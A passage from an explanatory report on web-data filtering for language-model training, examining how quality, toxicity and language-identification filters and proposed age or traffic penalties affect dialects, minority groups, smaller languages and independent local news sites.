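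The researchers also tested whether filters favor richer countries. Three of the filters at first showed a weak relation between scores and gross domestic product, but only because of China, which has a large economy and low scores. Without China, no filter showed a significant relation. This test compared whole countries, so it does not rule out a preference for richer people within a country. It does show that "filters favor the wealthy" is too broad a summary.

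All these tests ran one filter at a time, so they don't show how likely a page is to pass every filter in a pipeline. The study also left out every site without an "About" page, and these may include many of the smallest sites.

### How the reference corpus produces these preferences

A classifier like the GPT-3 replica learns a weight for each word and short phrase. The weight is positive if the phrase is more typical of the reference corpus than of ordinary web text, and negative if the reverse is true. To score a page, the classifier adds up the weights of its phrases and converts the total s into a probability:

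score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for "election", 0.8 for "senator", −0.5 for "my" and −0.3 for "grandmother". A page whose only weighted words are "election" and "senator" totals 2.0 and scores 0.88, while one with "my" and "grandmother" instead totals −0.8 and scores 0.31. The calculation does not measure accuracy, originality or writing quality. The second page scores lower because news reports and encyclopedias rarely contain phrases like "my grandmother".

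*AboutMe* shows how much the choice of reference corpus matters. Four of its classifiers had the same design and were trained on the same sample of ordinary web text, so they differed only in the text that curators had chosen as examples of good quality. The table gives the share of pages each would keep under the strict policy, where the average is 10%.

| Reference corpus | News and media sites | Research and university sites | Writing and book sites |
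|---|---|---|---|
| Pages shared and upvoted on Reddit | 32% | 16% | 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-shared pages and books | 27% | 22% | 24% |
| Wikipedia alone | 17% | 26% | 15% |

A news site was almost twice as likely to pass the filter when the curator used pages popular on Reddit as the reference corpus instead of Wikipedia, while a university site did better with Wikipedia. Sites about books did best with the mixture that included books. The filter's apparent judgment of quality is therefore largely a measure of how well a page's subject fits the reference corpus.

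It also matters who writes and chooses the reference text. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. They also cite research showing that Wikipedia has fewer editors from rural areas and covers those areas less fully. These findings are consistent with the lower scores of rural school newspapers, although neither study traced the gap to particular words.

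An auditor has to measure a filter's effect instead of guessing it from who made the reference corpus. Even if men wrote most of the reference text, a filter won't necessarily favor text about men. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested a filter that prefers text resembling Reddit-shared pages. The filter removed about 45% of the mentions of Western men in a Common Crawl sample, compared with 33% of the mentions of Western women. These figures count the people named in the text rather than its authors.

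Knowing a filter's reference corpus is not enough to predict who will lose, because the way the filter uses that corpus also matters. *AboutMe* tested a fifth filter that scored pages by how predictable their wording was to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Its ranking of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with that of the Wikipedia classifier.

### Do current classifiers show the same pattern?

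In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still cite the school study as evidence that developers' values can shape a quality filter. But filters have changed since that study. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational web pages, uses a classifier trained to predict a language model's ratings of educational value. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, the DCLM classifier treats two kinds of text as good: examples of a chatbot following instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

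The preference for certain topics has clearly survived. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, then examined what the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers selected. Both favored politics, health, science and history, as well as tutorials and academic writing. DCLM kept far more pages about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu, and more comment sections and creative writing. The essay on bluepenstrokes.com would therefore probably have a better chance of being kept by DCLM.

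Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's benefit came from its preferences for certain topics and formats. They trained small models on randomly chosen pages, keeping the same proportions of topics and formats as in the filter's output.

| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score without the filter | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Same mix of topics and formats, pages chosen at random | 53.8 | 52.8 |
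| Pages chosen by the filter | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Share of the filter's benefit that the mix alone gave | 84% | 35% |

FineWeb-Edu thus works largely by choosing subjects and formats, much like the older classifiers. DCLM gets more of its benefit from choosing among pages of the same kind. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from NVIDIA also give higher scores to text in an encyclopedic style.

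No published audit seems to have tested the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers for bias by authors' wealth or region, so it is unknown whether they also favor authors from educated or urban places. *Data Caricatures* (2025) includes FineWeb-Edu among 16 filters, but it examines dialect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits harmful-content filters according to the identities mentioned in sentences. The section "What happens to dialects, minority groups and smaller languages" covers that kind of evidence.

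The closest substitute is *QuRating* (2024), a paper on selecting text by a language model's ratings. *QuRating* applied its ratings, including one for educational value, which FineWeb-Edu also rates, to the *AboutMe* websites. It then sampled 10% of the pages, giving higher-rated pages a better chance. The sample kept 16% of the pages from research and university sites, 7% of those from DJs' sites, and 6% of those from bands' and women's fashion sites. Differences between regions were smaller, with East Asia lowest at 8% and no region much above 10%.

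The researchers judged these results slightly more balanced than those of the older filters. The imbalance grew much worse in every category when they took only the top-rated pages instead of sampling. This comparison is useful to curators choosing between downweighting and removal, because the same ratings produced a less skewed corpus when low-rated pages still had some chance of being included.

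Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, should be less skewed toward particular topics, because its curators rank each page only against others on the same topic. This would solve the problem in the invented example of the two towns. It would not help a rural student whose article about food ranks below a professional's because it is shorter or more personal, and only an audit of authors could show how often that happens.

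Outsiders can't run such an audit on most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filters in general terms, without the code or data needed to replicate them. The companies could easily run one because they have both the classifier and the pages.

### Adding age and traffic to the audit

To test a penalty on small, new or little-visited sites, an auditor would add each site's size, age and popularity to the information about its author. Small sites are plentiful, as Wettig and colleagues counted 14.7 million domains with up to about 1,000 documents each in their 200-billion-token corpus, and only 18,500 with more.

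The audit should then compare the same groups of authors before and after the penalty, in a pipeline that already includes the usual filters. It should test whether the penalty removes more individuals than organizations, or more rural authors than urban ones, because comparing new sites with old ones would only confirm that the rule works as intended. Controls for topic need care because a new site may exist to cover a new subject, and reporting only the gap within topics would hide the loss of that subject.

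Such an audit could reveal that a traffic penalty nearly erases the advantage individuals' pages had in the older results. Under the strict policy, the GPT-3 replica kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations'. If a traffic penalty then removed half of the individuals' remaining pages but only a tenth of the organizations', those shares would fall to 7.5% and 7.2%. These removal rates are hypothetical, and no published study gives the real ones.

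## What happens to dialects, minority groups and smaller languages

The best-known case of a filter removing legitimate minority text involves C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. They deleted any page that contained even one word from a list of sexual and offensive terms. The list's makers had compiled it to keep those terms out of search suggestions.

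Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a copy made without the word list. They sorted pages by dialect using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and on census data about race and ethnicity for the places they were posted from.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
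| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Much of what the list removed was not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be on removed pages. But the list also removed some pages it was meant to remove. Of the removed pages that the researchers read by hand, only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

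The list removed long pages more often than short ones. It removed about 8% of documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average removed page was over three times as long as the average page that stayed. A long court ruling is much more likely than a short product listing to contain at least one forbidden word.

Such filters can affect a group through text its members write, text about the group, or text in its dialect. These categories overlap only partly. A Black physicist may write lecture notes in standard English, a reporter who isn't transgender may cover a transgender plaintiff's lawsuit, and a soft-drink company may imitate African American slang. The school-newspaper and *AboutMe* audits examined authors, but the studies in this section mostly examine dialects and mentions of groups, so they can't show how much of a group's own writing a filter removes.

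### African American Language in newer corpora

*Data Caricatures* measured how much African American Language remains in 12 mainly English corpora. The study uses that term for the rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. The researchers counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label, using the same classifier as the C4 study. They sampled the four largest corpora. Some of their results are below.

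| Corpus | Documents labeled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

These corpora come from different crawls, so the best comparisons are between versions of the same corpus. The word list reduced the number of labeled documents in C4 from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, which is close to the earlier estimate of 42%. FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, has a share of labeled documents about one-thirtieth as large as FineWeb's. But even without the word list, C4 had only about one labeled document in 900, so most of the scarcity came from earlier steps or from how people write on the public web.

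#### The labels are often wrong

Three native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics or language technology checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found the dialect's features in fewer than half of the texts that the classifier had labeled, and the classifier was less accurate at higher probabilities. The annotators confirmed 44.7% of the texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts they didn't confirm were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These words may be good clues to the dialect in a tweet, but not in a list of keywords, which doesn't show how anyone speaks.

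The classifier gave about 60,000 C4 documents a probability of at least 0.5. A rough correction, using the share of documents that annotators confirmed in each probability range, leaves about 25,000, or 0.007% of the corpus. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out documents with lower probabilities and standard English pages that quote some dialect.

The same labeling problem weakens the study's main result about filters. The researchers ran 16 filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages labeled African American Language than to pages labeled White Mainstream English. The researchers used only pages with a label probability of at least 0.8, but annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of such pages in C4. Some filters may have been rejecting keyword lists,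 which a curator would want removed. The pages labeled African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, and many filters penalize short pages. The study compared average scores rather than removal rates, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how many pages a curator would lose.

Two of the other three filters used Wikipedia as a reference corpus. This is surprising, since Wikipedia contains little African American Language.

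A second experiment used more reliable examples of the dialect: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The filters therefore tended to score natural speech above more stylized writing, but transcribed conversations are rare online. This experiment had no matching standard English texts, so it can't show whether the filters penalized the dialect itself.

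#### Keeping more text is not enough

Much of the text that survives is a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% of the labeled documents in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in the style of rap lyrics. Among the C4 texts where annotators found features of the dialect, they judged that 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-written, and the rest included corporate social media posts and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. Some of these judgments may be mistaken, since annotators in an earlier study called 21% of texts by human speakers unnatural or machine-written.

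The word list also changed the mix of grammatical features. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequently detected feature before filtering but far less common afterward. Use of these features varies by region and class, so a filter may affect some African Americans more than others.

Removing the word list would not solve this on its own. Without the list, the annotators rated a larger share of the text as inappropriate or stereotyped, but they agreed so little on those questions that the ratings are weak evidence. A curator who wants to represent the dialect well has to check where the text comes from and ask speakers to read samples. A model may also need to understand the dialect without imitating it, because *Data Caricatures* cites research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots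 for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that filtering out text by or about minorities can limit a model's ability both to understand a dialect and to imitate it.

### Text about transgender people and Central Americans

Harmful-content filters also remove text because of the people it mentions. Stranisci and colleagues tested four such filters, including the C4 word list, on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or region of origin. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's requests and replies.

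| System | Flagged mentions of cisgender people | Flagged mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard, a guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge, a guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, a guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

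Of the four filters, only the C4 word list flagged transgender mentions more often. All three guardrails did too, but they act after training, so they don't change the corpus.

The rates are also easy to misread, because the researchers calculated them from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not from all the sentences the filters checked.

| | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
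|---|---|---|
| All sentences that mention them | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentences flagged by any filter | 5,000 | 30 |
| Sentences flagged by the word list | 2,400 | 23 |
| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 48% | 77% |
| Word list's share of all sentences | 2.4% | 2.3% |

Here the word list removes almost the same share of sentences about each group, yet the rates among flagged sentences are similar to the study's. The real removal rates could still differ a lot. To measure them, a curator would divide the number of removed sentences about each group by the total number of sentences about that group, including those that no filter flagged. The losses would also be larger when counted in whole pages, since C4's curators deleted an entire page for one forbidden word.

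#### The Central American figures

The most extreme results are for sentences that mention Central America. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%. For the nine other regions in the analysis, the word list flagged between 35% and 82% of sentences. But the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1% of the sentences that mention Central America, and Hatebase 0.2%.

A plausible explanation is that many of the sentences came from a few adult websites that repeat a nationality in their listings. This is only a guess, because the study does not report how many sentences or sites each region contributed. A rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences, so bad luck in a tiny sample is unlikely. But 400 near-copies of one advertisement would be weak evidence of how filters treat a news story from Guatemala, and the study's confidence intervals for these rates are calculated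 as if the sentences were independent. Anyone using the figure should first remove near-duplicates, count the sites, and recalculate the rate without the largest site.

#### Would people keep what the filters remove?

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. For example, they would have kept a description of how to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. They also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, such as advertisements that objectified sex workers.

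The 88.5% does not apply to all flagged text, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and mistakes are probably more common among those. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stranisci and colleagues call the annotation a first pass. It is good evidence that these filters make many mistakes on difficult sentences, but a poor estimate of how many they make overall.

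#### A benchmark that counts all the mentions

Stranisci and Hardmeier used a better denominator in their benchmark, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They collected five samples of about 103,000 Common Crawl pages, each with about 128,000 mentions of named people. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, then calculated the share of all mentions that each filter removed. "Postcolonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

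| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The C4 word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it removed few mentions of either. The quality filter removed between three and eleven times as many, and more of those mentions were of men. A curator who worries only about harmful-content filters could therefore miss most of these removals. The quality filter also didn't make the text safer, since it kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

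Part of the gender gap comes from what the pages are about. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, although it was not among their most common occupations in the full sample. The benchmark also covers only people with Wikidata entries, so it can't measure what happens to text about ordinary members of a group, who are more likely to appear on the small sites that a seeding defense would penalize.

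### Languages other than English

A page in a smaller language can fail before a quality filter even sees it, because the software has to recognize the language first. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, worked with more than 80 volunteers to label lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight language identification tools. They scored each tool by F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

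P is the share of the tool's labels for a language that are correct, and R is the share of that language's lines that the tool finds. A tool that finds 90% of the Swahili lines but is right only half the time when it labels a line Swahili has an F1 of about 0.64, or 64 out of 100.

The tools' scores, averaged over the languages each one supports, ranged from 43.5 to 79.3. GlotLID, which covers well over a thousand languages, scored 68.6 on this web text but 96.5 on a standard test of clean, translated sentences. The two tests cover different languages, so web text may not explain the whole drop. The tools probably do even worse on the rarest languages. The researchers had to use existing tools to find text for the volunteers to label, so languages those tools can't recognize hardly appear in the test.

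Large general-purpose models did not solve the problem when the researchers tried them. On a combined set of tests on African languages, GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 66.6, while GlotLID scored 90.6. Newer models may do better, but running one on billions of pages would cost far more than running GlotLID.

#### Small languages can disappear among larger ones

A language detector can be accurate on large languages and still produce an almost useless corpus for a small one. Suppose a small language has 10,000 pages online and a related large language has 100 million. The detector correctly labels 90% of the small language's pages and mislabels 0.1% of the large language's pages as the small one. The small language's corpus then contains 9,000 correct pages and 100,000 pages in the large language, so about 92% of it is in the wrong language.

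*FineWeb2* reports that a larger language sometimes accounts for more than 90% of the text in a smaller language's corpus. Its curators listed words common in one language but rare in others, and checked how many documents contained none of them. That share was above 10% for about a third of the 1,900 languages. They removed these documents, but the lists were too strict for some languages, including English-based pidgins. The curators therefore also checked web addresses for clues, such as the language's name or a matching country domain, which let them keep genuine pages that the text filter would have removed.

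The opposite mistake is to label text in a small language as a large one. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used software to remove English lines from their dataset, they had to exempt Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because the software too often mislabelled text in those languages as English.

Dialects make the problem harder because people also disagree about the labels. Most of the lines that volunteers labeled differently were in Arabic, often because one volunteer chose Modern Standard Arabic and another chose Egyptian Arabic. A curator who requires a single confident label could reject a page that mixes the two, even if every reader understands it.

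Pages in more than one language can be left out of both FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. FineWeb keeps pages with an English score of at least 0.65, and FineWeb2 starts with the rest. A page that is half English and half Māori might score too low for FineWeb. If GlotLID then labeled the page English, FineWeb2 would exclude it too, because FineWeb2 has no English corpus.

#### English settings do not fit every language

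Curators often apply one confidence threshold to every language. The multilingual corpus mC4, for example, requires 0.7. *FineWeb2* tested different thresholds by training small models and found that Arabic and Russian did best above 0.8, but Swahili at about 0.3. Even that low threshold removed almost 65% of the Swahili data, and a threshold of 0.7 would have removed more.

They then set a threshold for each language from its own scores:

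threshold = median − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, its threshold is 0.85. For a language with a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives 0.20, so the threshold is the lower limit of 0.30 instead.

Quality rules need similar changes. A rule about average word length that works for English will affect Chinese and German differently, since Chinese words have few characters and German words have many. The curators again trained models in nine languages, this time to compare the English settings with several ways of adapting them, and the adapted settings worked best. Models trained on the finished corpus outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. For some languages, a corpus designed by experts in that language did better still.

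Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, avoid setting separate thresholds by looking for unusual documents instead. They measure eight features of each document, including its length, repetition and language score. One of the algorithms they use, Isolation Forest, then splits the data at random until each document is alone. An unusual document takes fewer splits to isolate:

score = 2^(−h/c)

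Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the document, and c is the average expected for a dataset of that size. If c is 10, a document that takes 10 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76. The curators remove documents with high scores. Models trained on their corpus performed better than those trained on other multilingual corpora. But unusual text is not always bad. In a language whose corpus consists mostly of Bible translations, the only football forum could be the outlier.

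#### There may be little text left to choose from

Of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, and only 203 have at least 10,000. If a filter kept the best 10% of a 1,000-document corpus, 100 documents would remain.

Strict filtering can still help when a language has plenty of text. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a separate quality classifier for each language. A model trained on as little as 15% of the tokens matched the baseline's score on a standard knowledge test. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that training repeatedly on a small, high-quality German corpus worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered one, and that the gains continued even after seven passes.

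These results count against the idea that filtering always hurts languages other than English. But German has a large web, and Messmer and colleagues released filtered corpora for only 20 languages because the number of documents falls quickly after the largest ones. The 20 include Danish and Hungarian but not Swahili. Neither study shows that strict filtering would help a language with 1,000 documents. Both studies also measured the benefits by test scores, which may not reveal that a model has lost information about a particular community.

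Ziems and colleagues connect the problems of dialects and small languages. For both, language identification is often unreliable, and a quality model trained on a small reference corpus may classify unfamiliar wording as bad writing.

### Why a penalty on small sites could affect all of these groups

None of these studies tested a penalty based on a site's size, age or traffic, so the claim that such a penalty would disproportionately affect minority groups is an inference. The evidence for it varies.

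The closest evidence on dialects is a small analysis in *Data Caricatures*. The researchers looked up the sources of C4's African American Language texts in a list of 99,015 popular websites, and only 5% of the texts came from listed sites. This suggests that a traffic penalty would affect most of the other 95%. But the analysis did not cover standard English texts. If only 5% of those came from listed sites too, the penalty would affect both dialects equally. C4's web addresses are public, so a curator could check the standard English texts with little effort.

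A traffic penalty could also make the surviving text less representative. Most of the texts that matched the list came from entertainment sites, which host material such as song lyrics. A curator who favored popular sites might keep the lyrics but lose personal blogs and neighborhood forums. Members of a group who post mainly on large social platforms would be less affected, if the crawler can fetch their posts.

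Curation could mainly change who wrote the text about a group. Large news sites would still mention transgender people, for example, while a small support group's website might disappear from the data. Outsiders could then write a larger share of the mentions, even if the total number stayed almost the same.

The inference is strongest for small languages, because so many of their corpora consist mostly of Bible and Wikipedia pages. Consider an invented language with these sources:

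| Source | Documents before the penalty | Documents after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bible site | 600 | 600 |
| Wikipedia | 300 | 300 |
| Ten community sites | 100 | 0 |

The corpus keeps 90% of its documents, but they are all scripture and encyclopedia articles. Any recipes, local news and everyday conversation were probably on the community sites it lost. In some languages, the remaining large sources may also include state media, which could make the corpus easier to manipulate (see "How much protection downweighting gives against seeding").

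The before-and-after audit described in "How to test whether a filter favors affluent and mainstream sources" could measure these losses if it also counted the surviving text in each dialect and language. It would still need information about who wrote the text about a group, because a count of mentions can't distinguish a community's own account from someone else's.

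## New sites and independent publishers

Local news is the hardest case for a rule based on a site's age or traffic. A genuine start-up and a fake local news site both begin with a new domain, few links and few readers, and publish fluent stories under the name of a real place. The start-up may also be the only outlet reporting on its town's schools and water bills.

### A genuine start-up beside a fake one

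The Grainger County Journal began publishing in Tennessee in March 2025. *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), an annual count by the Medill Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's journalism school, includes it among the start-ups. The "Flagstaff Post" has an equally ordinary name, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified it as a Russian propaganda front. It belonged to John Mark Dougan's network of 167 websites, which used AI to write their content.

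The Journal would get about 0.09 out of 1 on Loth and colleagues' age score in December 2026 if its domain was registered when it launched. A propaganda site launched in the same month as the Journal would get the same score.

The table compares what a curator would probably find at a typical site of each kind.

| Feature | Genuine start-up | Fake local site | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
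| Domain age | Months | Months, or years if the operator bought an old domain | No |
| Incoming links | Few | Few, or many from the operator's other sites | No |
| Readers | Few | Few | No |
| Fluent text about the area | Yes | Yes | No |
| Named staff | People whom residents can meet | Invented people, or nobody | Yes, if someone checks the names outside the site |
| Original reporting | Interviews and facts that no earlier page contains | Copied or generated stories | Yes, but checking is slow |
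| Corrections | Dated notes on particular stories | Usually none | Weakly, since a new site may not have needed one yet |
| Ownership | A named person or organization | Hidden or false | Yes, if a public record confirms it |

The features that best distinguish real sites from fake ones depend on facts outside the site. A language model can invent a reporter's name and biography, but the county clerk would have no memory of meeting that reporter. The text alone is weaker evidence, because a fake site can summarize real council minutes accurately, and a careful seeding campaign might publish a hundred true stories for each false one.

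Ownership is easiest to check for nonprofits because their US tax filings are public. The Medill Local News Initiative found that 44% of standalone local news sites were nonprofits in 2025. A curator who trusted only nonprofits would penalize most of the other sites because they are run for profit.

#### How researchers recognize a real local site

The Medill Local News Initiative's *Methodology* describes a working version of this check. For each standalone site, the researchers record the city, the year it started, its nonprofit status and its founder or owner. They read the site's stories to see whether they cover the eight subjects that the Federal Communications Commission calls critical information needs. They drop sites that have published nothing for six months.

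Patch has 11,000 local domains, too many to read individually, so the researchers wrote a program that collected the headline, byline, date and address of each domain's ten latest stories. They counted a domain as active if at least two of those stories were originally reported and less than a month old. A curator could easily copy this procedure, but it was designed to find which of a known company's sites were active. It would be much less reliable if an operator were trying to deceive the curator, because bylines and dates are easy to fake.

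Patch also shows that a large group of similar sites under one owner isn't proof of a fake network. It has about 65 times as many domains as Dougan did.

A curator also cannot demand that most of a site's stories be local. *Assessing Local Journalism* (2018) examined more than 16,000 stories that outlets provided to 100 randomly chosen US communities over seven days. Only about 17% of the stories were local, and 20 of the communities got no local stories at all. These figures are old and describe communities rather than single outlets, but they suggest that many established newspapers would fail a threshold of, say, 50% local stories. In a slow month, a small paper could fail even Patch's threshold of two original stories in ten.

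### How many there are of each

The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) gives the latest count of genuine start-ups, with 287 launched in the United States between 2022 and 2026. *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese trade-press article on the same research, gives a total of 75 for the past year, during which 170 newspapers closed or merged.

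These counts leave out many honest new sites. The researchers exclude business journals, community newsletters, message boards and sites mainly about entertainment, and they don't count the personal blogs and club pages that an age rule would also affect. The counts also include some print newspapers. In the 2025 report, just under 80% of more than 300 recent start-ups were digital.

On the other side, NewsGuard (2026) announced in March that it had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms" with the detection company Pangram Labs. NewsGuard counts a site only if it meets four criteria, two of which are clear evidence that AI produced a substantial part of the content and strong evidence that nobody significantly oversaw it. Chatbot error messages left in articles would be one sign of missing oversight. A fake site whose operator edits the text carefully could therefore escape the count.

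The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the total had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means adding about 125 sites a month on average, so the reported monthly rate implies a sharp acceleration. Some of that acceleration may come from the new detection system finding sites that already existed.

If the figure of 300 to 500 content farms a month is accurate, that is 3,600 to 6,000 a year, or 48 to 80 for every local news start-up. This ratio is the best numerical argument for an age rule in news. Even a curator who isn't worried about seeding would want to exclude most of those farms from a corpus.

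But the ratio compares different populations. NewsGuard's count is not limited to local news, while the start-up count covers only US local outlets that passed a manual check. Many of the farms exist to earn advertising money, and few may be trying to influence a model. The ratio also does not measure the share of all new domains that are seeded, since most new domains belong to shops, clubs, projects and people with no connection to news.

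#### Abuse rates for new domains

The abuse rates that security companies publish for newly registered domains are a poor base rate for seeding. The companies usually count phishing, malware and spam, and some also treat parked domains, which have no real content, as suspicious. Ordinary filters would probably discard a phishing page because it has little text and imitates a login form. A seeding site publishes readable articles and doesn't have to break any security rule.

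A useful estimate of how often new domains contain planted text would require people to check a random sample of those that had already passed a pipeline's filters. Any downweighting based on that estimate would also need a time limit. A content farm that an age rule excludes at three months will pass the same rule at three years if its operator keeps paying for the domain. A start-up may close before then, so the rule could exclude its site for as long as it exists. A temporary reduction in weight would do less damage than exclusion (see "Ways to keep more honest sites").

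#### Where the start-ups are

A rule that downweights new sites would affect more outlets in cities than in rural areas. Axios (2025) reported that new digital outlets mostly serve major cities and coastal regions, partly because nearly half are nonprofits that depend on philanthropy. The Medill Local News Initiative reviewed the 10,000 largest journalism grants of the previous five years and found that 95% went to organizations in urban areas.

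Each excluded site could matter more in rural areas. In its 2025 report, the Medill Local News Initiative counted 238 counties with no professional local news source, up 26 in a year. If someone started an outlet in one of those counties, an age rule would remove the county's only professional local news source from the corpus. The initiative also listed 249 counties that had a single source and at least a 40% chance of losing it within ten years. Median household income in those counties was about $54,000, compared with $78,000 nationally. If a new site replaced the last newspaper in one of them, an age rule would leave the county with no current local reporting in the corpus.

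### When established publishers lose their readers

A traffic rule could remove honest publishers that are neither small nor new. Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports a 50% drop in digital traffic to local newspapers' websites, which 久遠 places over four years. The 2025 report found that monthly page views at the 100 largest newspapers tracked by the analytics company Comscore fell by more than 45% on average over four years, and only 11 gained any readers.

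If a curator downweights any news site with fewer than 10,000 visits a month, a newspaper whose monthly visits have fallen from 18,000 to 9,000 over four years will be downweighted, although its reporting may be just as accurate as before. A threshold based on rank would be more stable, because a site keeps its rank if its rivals lose readers at the same pace. But if readers move from newspapers to other kinds of site, newspapers will still fall in the rankings.

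AI may have caused part of the decline. The 2025 report points to search engines that summarize stories, which leads fewer people to visit the source. If so, a rule that downweights low-traffic sites would penalize publishers whose work was useful enough to summarize.

Changes in search rankings can have the same effect. After Google's updates of September 2023 and March 2024, some independent publishers reported losing most of their search visitors. Google said it wanted to show fewer pages made for search engines instead of people. A site's traffic after the updates partly reflected Google's judgment of it, so a curator who used that traffic would also be relying on that judgment, whether or not it was right.

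The curator would be guessing at the readership of the smallest publishers. The Medill Local News Initiative notes that no widely accepted, easily accessible system tracks online readership, especially for the thousands of papers in small and mid-sized markets.

### What a publisher loses by being absent

A publisher can be missing from a model's training text, from the live search that many AI assistants use, or from both. Training text affects what a model can recall without searching, while live search fetches pages when somebody asks a question. The two systems can use different crawlers and rules, so a site penalized in one is not necessarily penalized in the other.

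A start-up news site might reveal that its town's water board hid a failed safety test, and a resident might ask an assistant about it a year later.

| | Live search finds the start-up | Live search misses the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up in the training text | The assistant can cite the story and may recognize the publisher | The assistant may recall the story, probably without a link |
| Start-up absent from the training text | The assistant can cite the story but has no background on the publisher | The assistant can use the story only if another source repeated it |

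If a larger paper followed up the story, a model could learn about the safety test without learning who uncovered it. The resident would still get the right answer, but the start-up would lose the credit. If no other outlet reported the story, the resident would lose the answer as well.

Leaving a publisher out of a training corpus can also affect how a model rates it. As the first section described, Llama rated one new domain as not credible because it found no track record. If curators use a model's ratings to choose the next corpus, a site left out of one corpus could get a low rating and be left out of the next. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens repeatedly.

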